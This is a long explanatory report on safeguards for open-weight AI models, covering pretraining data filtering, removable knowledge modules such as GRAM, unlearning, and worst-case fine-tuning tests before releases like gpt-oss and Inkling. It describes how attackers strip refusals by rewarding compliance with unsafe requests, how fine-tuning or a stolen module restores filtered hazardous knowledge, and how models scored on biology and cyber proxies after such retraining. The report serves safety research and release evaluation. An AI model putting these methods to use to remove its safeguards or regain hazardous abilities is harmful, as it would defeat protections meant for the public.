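The cost measure compares all this with C₀, the cheapest way to reach the same performance without the release, and for these models C₀ is tiny. O'Brien and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already public, scores 65% on the robust biology questions, far above their own unfiltered model. Anyone who wants that much proxy knowledge can use Llama, so releasing either the filtered or the unfiltered model transferred nothing new at this level.

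Even if no such model existed, an attacker could train an equivalent from scratch on unfiltered web text, which is public. The 15,632 processor-hours would cost about $63,000 at the $4 per hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100. Filtering this model could not make an attacker spend more than that, however expensive the missing data might be. The limit is much higher for larger models. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours to train, which would cost $8.4 million at the same price. Filtering therefore helps most when a model is expensive to train and more capable than anything else people can download.

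### A case in which the data is free

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from words. Filtering is already the usual safeguard for open models of this kind. For instance, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the properties of those proteins but barely changed their performance on others. The effect was larger in bigger models. Unfiltered models improved a good deal at predicting the effects of mutations between the smallest size and the largest. Filtered models improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral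 ones, with a plausible range of 13% to 60% for the viral figure.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, from roughly $15 at 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 for the largest model, at 3 billion. Because the sequences are public, the researchers included no cost for finding them.

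A filter that had worked well was easy to reverse because the data was freely available, as one would expect from the first row of the table. The researchers conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for such models and that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. A model trained without a particular family of viruses mostly failed to learn the missing ability from other families, which supports controlling the data, since restricting a fairly small set of sequences might be enough. These results come from a single model design, with one training run for each version, and the tests measure prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

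### Smaller and larger language models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their main idea was to filter single tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about greenhouse farming mentions a foodborne illness in one sentence, a document filter must keep or drop the whole article, while a token filter removes only the medical words.

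They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was one seven-thousandth of the computation they had used with token filtering and about one thirtieth with document filtering. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed little or no loss in subjects further from medicine.

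The advantage under fine-tuning was much smaller. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. The model trained with their best token filter needed 13 times as many tokens as the model treated with the unlearning method RMU, but the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered documents, had reported an advantage of more than ten times over safeguards added after pretraining. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery. Together they show that the advantage depends heavily on the set-up, and that a 7,000-fold slowdown in pretraining does not predict how much fine-tuning is needed to undo a filter.

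It is also unclear whether filters on much larger models would last longer. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, bigger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Bigger protein models needed more. Casper and colleagues also worry that larger models may learn more from each document that slips through, and so may need stricter filters. These follow-up experiments all used models smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*.

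OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model is about 17 times that size, and there the result was disappointing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous material, particularly on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the cut's effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well on biology tests, so the halving had no visible effect.

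Wallace and colleagues took the result to mean that filtering had not produced an easy gain in safety, but also that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. If halving the data made no difference, adding some back might make little difference too.

The comparison says little about thorough filtering. Suppose a fact appears in n documents and a filter removes each of them with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance that none is left is

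qⁿ

For a fact that appears in ten documents, halving the data (q = 0.5) has about a one in a thousand chance of removing every mention. A filter that catches 98% of documents, as the keyword list did in its test, has about an 82% chance. Real filters tend to miss similar documents together, so the second calculation is too simple, but the difference is large enough to explain why one experiment found an effect and the other did not. The two OpenAI models may also differ in ways other than their biology data. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how developers carry it out, and complain that model cards often leave out the details needed for a precise comparison.

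### Supplying the missing text

To test whether filtered models can use facts that a user supplies, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each model answered the questions with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model when they were given it.

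A filtered model with circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of text on the filtered topic, whatever its source. But none of the defences resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then put the answer in the prompt.

The test was easy for the attacker. The researchers had asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, and they always supplied the right abstract. Success shows that a filtered model can read a text and pick out an answer, but not that it could combine several papers, notice that one of them is wrong or apply them to a new problem, all of which may require background that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a small gap remained because the best performance may need both stored knowledge and supplied text.

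They also point out that a person who can find the right document can read it without a model. A public document lowers both C₀ and C₁ in the cost measure, so a model that only repeats it adds little. The model adds more if it explains the document to someone who could not otherwise follow it, or searches thousands of documents for the useful one.

The same result can be an advantage for a hosted model. A provider could train a model without the sensitive material and give vetted researchers a database that the model consults for them.

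### Knowledge, propensity and skill

Filtering has been least effective against toxic text and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss 2025 experiments by Maini and colleagues and by a separate group led by Li (not the group behind WMDP). Both groups trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suspected that a model has to learn something about harmful behaviour to avoid it.

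O'Brien and colleagues examined two of Maini and colleagues' models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt that contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked on these models, so the problem lay with filtering rather than the models. The researchers caution that results from small models may not hold for large ones.

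They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, which a model can pick up from almost any text. The result from the tiny model with one adjustable number also suggests this. Compliance is close to a single rule that applies to every request, so a model can learn it from a few examples, whereas it can learn a body of technical facts only from text that contains them.

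Rathi and Radford's work on refusals adds some support. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with the best token filter refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. They think this task was easy because the model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text uses familiar words, so a model that wasn't trained on abusive uses of them has less basis for recognizing it. The filtering method also mattered, since the model trained on data filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

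Other cases fit the hypothesis less well. Casper and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on biological models as evidence that filtering out a whole scientific field can produce durable safeguards, but filtering out niche topics does not. Under the hypothesis, a niche topic should be among the easiest things to keep out, because it is very precise knowledge and comes from very few documents. Filtering it out probably fails because the rest of the field stays in the data. A model that has learned nearly everything about a family of viruses may need little extra information about one member, though the protein models did not generalise so readily from one family to another. The amount of related material a filter has to remove may therefore matter as much as the precision of the target.

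The protein models also show that the hypothesis covers what filtering can keep out of a model, but not how long it stays out. The ability they lacked came from a small, identifiable part of the data, and removing that part worked as the hypothesis predicts. Restoring the ability then cost less than $80. Precise knowledge is hard to restore only if its sources are hard to get, and much of it is in published papers.

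The hypothesis doesn't clearly cover skill. Fixing a failed experiment or finding a flaw in a program depends partly on general reasoning, which a model can learn from harmless text. Casper and colleagues treat as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data. They also doubt whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity. To repair a weakness, a programmer has to find it and understand how someone could exploit it. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning to attack software would probably also make the model much less useful to defenders.

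## Experiments on confining knowledge to removable modules

Filtering the pretraining data gives a developer one model with a fixed set of knowledge. A developer who also wants a version that can discuss advanced virology with vetted researchers has to pretrain a second model. Covering every combination of four sensitive subjects, each either included or filtered out, would take 2⁴ = 16 training runs. Filters also depend on imperfect labels, as the errors in O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list showed.

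Gradient routing addresses both problems by controlling where in the weights a model stores what it learns. The developer trains the model on all the text but steers what it learns from the sensitive part into reserved weights, then deletes those weights from any copy that should lack the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and later work tested two versions of it, Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM, more thoroughly.

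### Which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, every document nudges every weight. Gradient routing divides the weights into a shared part θ_S and a removable module θ_M, and gives each its own switch:

θ_S ← θ_S − g_S · η ∇_S L

θ_M ← θ_M − g_M · η ∇_M L

Here L is the usual next-token loss, η is the step size, and ∇_S and ∇_M are the slopes of the loss with respect to each part. The document's label sets the switches g_S and g_M to 1 or 0. Selective Gradient Masking uses the following settings, where "dual-use" text has both helpful and harmful applications.

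| Label on the document | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Shared and module | Module only |
| None, or uncertain | Shared and module | Shared and module |
| Confidently general | Shared only | Shared only |

During training on dual-use text, the shared weights can supply grammar and general knowledge, so the module only has to learn what is specific to the subject. On text confidently classified as general, the model uses only the shared weights, which trains them to work without the module. Before release, the developer sets the module's weights, θ_M, to zero or leaves them out of the file.

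### One document from start to finish

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, uses a separate module for each sensitive subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) first tested it on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four of the topics had their own modules, including alien encounters, which would cover a story about a boy called Samuel who finds a spaceship on his farm.

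1. The story's label is "alien encounters", so the training program switches on the shared weights and the alien module. The other three modules stay off.
2. The model reads as far as "saw a shiny" and gives "spaceship" a low probability, so the loss is high.
3. The program works out how each active weight should change to make "spaceship" more likely. It always applies the change to the alien module, but applies it to the shared weights in only 30% of such batches.
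4. Stories on the 44 ordinary topics train the shared weights. Half the time the program also switches on and trains a randomly chosen module, so that ordinary writing works whether or not a module is present.
5. After training, the developer deletes the alien module.

Roland and colleagues had the trained model continue the opening of a story about Samuel. With the module in place, the model wrote that Samuel met a small glowing alien in his yard. When the module was removed, it wrote that he looked out of the window and saw tiny robots working in the fields. A separate model trained without any alien stories also wrote about a robot. Without the module, the original model still wrote fluently and retained information about related things, such as machines that whirr, but it no longer wrote about aliens.

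### When labels are missing

One reason to route labelled sensitive text to a removable module instead of filtering it out is that routing can still work on documents the labels miss. Suppose a model's output on some sensitive fact is s + m, where s comes from the shared weights and m from the module, and the right answer is 1. Labelled documents have already raised m to 0.9, while s is 0. An unlabelled document on the same fact then moves each part by half the remaining error of 0.1, so s rises to 0.05 and m to 0.95. The output is now correct, so further documents change nothing, and deleting the module leaves an output of 0.05.

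If a filter had missed the same document, a model with no module would have trained on it. The shared weights would have moved from 0 to 0.5, and then to 0.75 after a second missed document.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They observed it in a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing reduced the model's ability to predict them more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them, but it also worsened performance on the other stories. When all of the forest and tree stories were labeled, filtering was the most durable method.

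Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption more precisely in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using Selective Gradient Masking. The original method blocked the learning signal as it passed through parts of some layers, which disturbed the rest of training and still let sensitive text change some shared weights. Selective Gradient Masking calculates the updates normally, then discards those that dual-use text would make to the shared weights in every layer.

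Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the module meant to hold the Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the shared weights, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, almost any Spanish sentence is easy to tell from English, so the module probably absorbs unlabelled Spanish more easily than it would absorb a dangerous branch of biology surrounded by ordinary biology.

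### Removing biology from an encyclopaedia

Shilov and colleagues' more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. They tried to remove knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

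The table gives each method's compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same performance with 1% of its training compute. A high penalty is good on biology and bad on everything else. The last column shows how many biology tokens an attacker had to fine-tune on to restore the model to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Biology tokens to recover |
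|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| RMU (unlearning) | not given | not given | not given | 13 million |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they were trained on other articles in place of the removed biology. By this measure, Selective Gradient Masking has a penalty of about 5% of the training compute (the paper also gives 6%), but it removed slightly more biology than the strict filter while keeping more medicine and chemistry.

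Recovering the biology knowledge took seven times as much text as it did with RMU, which hides knowledge by scrambling a model's activations. Biology makes up 3.7% of the encyclopaedia's 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million, so the attacker needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the whole encyclopaedia contains. That is close to teaching the subject from the beginning, as one would expect if the knowledge had been removed. Shilov and colleagues also compared their model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all had similar general knowledge. Their model resisted relearning for about as long as the weakly filtered one, so its durability was not just a result of being a worse model.

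These models are far too small to give meaningful answers on WMDP, so all the evidence comes from how well they predict text. The attacker's data was also free, and training a model of this size is cheap.

### Four subjects and sixteen configurations

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Their measure, the compute ratio, is

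(steps at which an ordinary model reached the same loss) / (steps in its whole training)

A model with a ratio of 1 therefore matches the ordinary model, and one with a ratio of 0.5 matches the ordinary model as it was halfway through training. The table gives the full figures for the children's stories. MaxEnt, in the last row, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about a subject.

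| Method | Ordinary topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are fairly high because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English. GRAM and filtering gave nearly identical results, while fine-tuning undid almost all of MaxEnt's effect. On the scientific and technical data, GRAM again came close to filtering, and it produced five versions with the compute needed for one.

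Four modules, each present or absent, give sixteen configurations. The main comparisons cover six: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. Virology performance was as good with all four modules present as with the virology module alone. The other ten configurations will probably work too, but that is an extrapolation from these six.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, using models with 400 million parameters. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, though GRAM's general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). However, they removed the labels at random. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, perhaps those with unusual vocabulary, and the module might then have few labelled examples of that kind to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors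 as an open question.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the realistic experiments they were frozen only about half the time, a proportion the developer chooses. On the children's stories, letting the shared weights learn from all the special topics instead of none raised the compute ratio for topics kept from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised it for topics removed from 0.69 to 0.89. Freezing the shared weights more often therefore makes deletion cleaner but weakens the full model.

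### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap in performance between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. But the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects. Someone who downloads a model cares about what it can do, not how far it trails an unfiltered model of the same size.

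Fine-tuning also recovered relatively less in larger models, partly because the attack always used about half a million tokens per subject. That is about a fifth of the subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this trend is expected with a fixed budget. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as many tokens to attack their own filtered models.

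The results for the two largest sizes come from single runs. The 5-billion-parameter run also used a different procedure for combining updates, which probably inflated its score on the subject it kept.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM both require a developer to pretrain the model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to do something similar with existing models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks ("experts"). The developer copies the experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text, and weakens the originals. Further training then sends hazardous text to the copies and general text to the originals. Finally, the developer removes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to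 clean up what remains.

The largest-scale evidence for removable modules so far comes from tests of REX on three open-weight models. In one of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, REX lowered the score on WMDP biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, and 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning then raised it to 42.8%. The same fine-tuning raised the score of a version treated with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%.

The comparison is less favourable to REX than it looks. Jin and colleagues describe a procedure in which the developer reattaches the copied experts for this later training and removes them again before delivery. New hazardous knowledge can therefore collect in experts that the public never receives. Someone who downloads the reduced model would fine-tune it without those experts, and would probably use biology papers rather than ordinary text. The clean-up step is also a concern because, in other researchers'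 tests, RMU has mostly hidden knowledge rather than deleted it.

Modules can also be much finer-grained. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles, each of which used its own selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. They argue that gradient routing doesn't scale to so many sources because each would need its own module. In their Wikipedia tests, they "removed" an article by using a neighbouring article's neurons instead. That may suit a hosted model, but anyone with the weights could select the original neurons again. Before releasing the weights, a developer would need to set those neurons permanently to zero, which Ghosal and colleagues describe as an option.

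### Publishing the reduced model

A developer could use these methods to keep a full model on its own servers for vetted users and publish a version without the sensitive modules, as Roland and colleagues briefly suggest. This would reduce one of the main drawbacks of filtering, since a vaccine researcher could apply for access to the full model instead of losing the capability altogether. The public would still get the benefits of open weights for everything else.

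The full model has to be useful before anything is deleted from it. With Shilov and colleagues' default settings, their Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before deletion, so it had never learned the subject well. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after, which is somewhat below the filters' 95%.

A developer can also get two versions more simply, by pretraining on filtered data, publishing that model, and privately training an add-on with the sensitive text. Roland and colleagues tested this using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and it did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. GRAM was better at combining several subjects and coping with missing labels. Combining subjects matters mainly to a company serving many kinds of customer. For an open release, GRAM's tolerance of missing labels is the stronger reason to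 prefer it, because real labels are incomplete.

Deleting a module raises *a*, the term in the cost measure for adding what the model lacks, but it has the same weaknesses as filtering. Nobody has tried to reteach a GRAM model the deleted knowledge with a large, carefully chosen dataset. Shilov and colleagues expect their own models to be as vulnerable as filtered ones to information supplied in a prompt.

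Keeping a full version creates a risk that filtering alone does not. Because the public and private versions share most of their weights, a thief would need to steal only a module rather than the whole private model. Each module in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model has 49.2 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Anyone who obtained the virology module could attach it to the published weights and restore the capability without training, so *a* would fall to almost nothing for everyone who received the module. This would not work if the developer had since changed the published weights enough that the module no longer fitted. A developer relying on this arrangement would have to protect the modules at least as carefully as the full model.

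Some abilities may be impossible to confine to a module. Cloud and colleagues note that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible where harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily. Hacking is a likely example of this problem, both for modules and for filtering. The experiments measured how well models predict text on a subject, so they provide little evidence about whether a model with the module removed could still plan an experiment or troubleshoot a failed one.

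Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of a leading commercial model. Roland and colleagues also don't know how it interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation. They expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

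## Worst-case tests before release and the decisions they inform

Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what other people could turn the model into. Developers have usually measured how the model behaves as released. Wallace and colleagues point out that reports on earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates don't measure what the model could do after someone retrains it.

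Models of very different ability often get similar refusal scores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports results for six open-weight models and three hosted ones. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, all nine score between 98.0% and 99.8%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, they range from 46% to 80%. Scores vary more on FORTRESS, a safety test with adversarial prompts, with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% for Inkling and 96% for the hosted Claude Fable 5. The gap between DeepSeek and Inkling matters to a business that runs either model as supplied, but it no longer holds once someone retrains them.

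A worst-case test evaluates a model after the tester has tried to make it as dangerous as a capable adversary could. In terms of the cost measure, the tester spends *s* to remove the model's refusals and as much of *a* as the adversary would spend to add what is missing, then records the model's performance. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models.

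### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked how capable the larger model was compared with existing ones, and whether it would advance the frontier in biology or cybersecurity. They also asked how far and how easily someone could raise its scores after release.

The testers assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build an equivalent model from scratch. That last assumption is safe for a budget of $1 million but doubtful for one of $9 million, because the original training run would have cost about $8.4 million. An adversary with $9 million would mainly lack expertise.

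The researchers first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held up. They then trained the model on specialist tasks, giving it a web browser for biology and a computer terminal for cybersecurity.

The table compares the version trained for biology with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) on OpenAI's own tests.

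| Test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that people seldom write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
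| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failure in unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |

Gryphon Free Response shows most clearly why refusals are a poor measure of ability. The released model scored zero because it declined to answer, so testing only that version would have revealed nothing about what the model could do. The retrained model scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

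Adding new skills was harder, and it was slow work even for OpenAI. The retrained model stayed below the expert score of 54% on ProtocolQA, although the researchers had built extra training data specifically for finding errors in protocols. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. The capability-transfer view predicts roughly this pattern.

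SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with the researchers. On average, the retrained versions did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The paper's summary, which puts gpt-oss below o3, therefore fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's.

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating known biological threats. By then, OpenAI was treating a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

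In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. It used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Scores on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attack requires a chain of steps, every model failed every time unless it received hints.

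The released model never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or dropping a promising approach too early. Repeated attempts would help somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that with 367 attempts at each professional challenge, the model would solve 75% of them at least once. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

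The researchers got round the rival open models' refusals where necessary, but did not train those models further or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. Suppose the retrained gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and an unmodified rival scores 56. If the same training would have brought the rival to 59, releasing gpt-oss adds one point rather than four.

This bias makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk was small. Without extra training or browsing, gpt-oss was also no great advance, since on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored about as well. But nobody had measured how dangerous the rival models could become in the hands of the same adversary, even though that worst case was the baseline for the whole comparison.

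OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The study covered two of the three kinds of risk the company tracked. It left out self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because the researchers thought gpt-oss was far below the High level and that a little more training wouldn't change that.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines credits OpenAI's work on fine-tuning as one of the influences on its assessment of Inkling, the model it released on 15 July 2026. The company tested internally whether the model had dangerous knowledge and could use it, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst case. It also gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

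According to Inkling's model card, the tests included versions with refusals suppressed, to show what the model could do without its safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling posed no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The card gives no scores for the altered versions, so readers can't tell from it how thorough the testing was or how close the results came to showing a material added risk.

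The conclusion is plausible on general ability alone. GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, scores 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, while Inkling scores 64%. An attacker who wanted these skills from an open model would have had little reason to choose Inkling. This evidence is indirect, because a model that is weaker in general can still be stronger on one dangerous subject.

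Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, even if it added no new ones. The question became more pressing two weeks later, when the company released a smaller version. In their compressed forms, Inkling needs at least 600 GB of processor memory and Inkling-Small needs 180 GB, which fits on a single high-end processor. Yet Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the small model a score of 40 on a general index of ability and the large one 41. In the cost measure, such a release lowers *r*, the cost of running the model, without raising the best performance anyone can reach, so a test that compares only top scores would not detect this change. The company concluded that Inkling-Small, like Inkling, added no material risk.

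Other developers have not consistently published assessments. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral offered a framework for filtering users' inputs but no further capability testing.

### What a worst-case test can establish

A tester tries some set of methods T and reports the best result. After release, people can use any method in a larger set A. If P(m) is the performance that method m produces, then

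max { P(m) : m in T } ≤ max { P(m) : m in A }

so the measured worst case is a lower bound on the real one. A high score shows that the danger exists, whereas a low score may only show that the testers didn't find the right method. Wallace and colleagues list several things they might have missed, including larger and more varied training sets, better software around the model, and further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

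The inequality assumes that outsiders can do whatever the tester did. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers have, so its result may be above what most people could have achieved in 2025 and still below what the best-equipped could. Both levels matter for a release decision, because what most people could achieve is closer to the immediate risk, and a single skilled group can share what it makes.

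The set A also grows after release. OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed at cybersecurity largely because it handled long tasks badly, and earlier research had found that software that tracks a model's progress and divides up the work can help with that. Later software could therefore make the same weights more dangerous. Few attackers will bother to improve an old model if they can download a newer one that does better without help, so an old test result is most worrying for a model that remains the best available.

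Most of the tasks, like WMDP's questions, are proxies, and none measures whether the model would enable a novice to succeed. Wallace and colleagues treat the scores as one part of a wider judgement about likely attackers and available safeguards.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each chose the test methods, judged the results and made the release decision, though both brought in outsiders. A developer that wants to release a model has some incentive to stop testing once the results are reassuring. Giving an outside tester full access to the weights would reduce that problem, as would publishing the scores along with how much effort went into the testing.

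### How small steps add up

Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk. As a rule for releases, the standard might be written

P_new − P_best ≤ δ

where P_new is the new model's worst-case score, P_best is the best worst-case score among models that are already public, and δ is the largest increase the developer will accept. Once the model is out, it can become the new P_best, so small steps add up here just as small cuts in C₀ do. With an allowance of 4 points, ten releases can add 40, although every one of them obeyed the rule. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's results have margins of error several points wide, so a step of 4 points may look like no change at all. Ten developers in a row could honestly report that they had found no significant advance.

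Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. The simplest absolute standard is a ceiling, under which developers don't release a model whose worst-case score exceeds D. Developers could also keep the marginal rule but compare every new model with those available on some fixed date, so that the result includes every increase since then.

Once one developer has published a model above a ceiling, holding back a similar model gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little harm. The marginal rule avoids this problem, but it lets the least cautious developer set the baseline for everyone. Özcan and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which Anthropic had warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might carry a high risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored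 higher on general benchmarks. Those scores don't prove that DeepSeek's model was as dangerous, but if it was, a third developer could have published an equivalent model and correctly reported a marginal risk of about zero.

The baseline rose again in July 2026. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Developers who compare their next releases with Kimi K3 will find a marginal standard easier to meet than OpenAI did in 2025.

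### What developers and their critics propose

Kimi K3 also set off a policy dispute. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers that it accused of copying American models by distillation. On 24 July, the chip maker Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing a ban on open weights. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

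The signatories accept much of the capability-transfer argument. They write that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Much of the letter makes the economic argument that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models, keep prices down and prevent customers from becoming dependent on one supplier.

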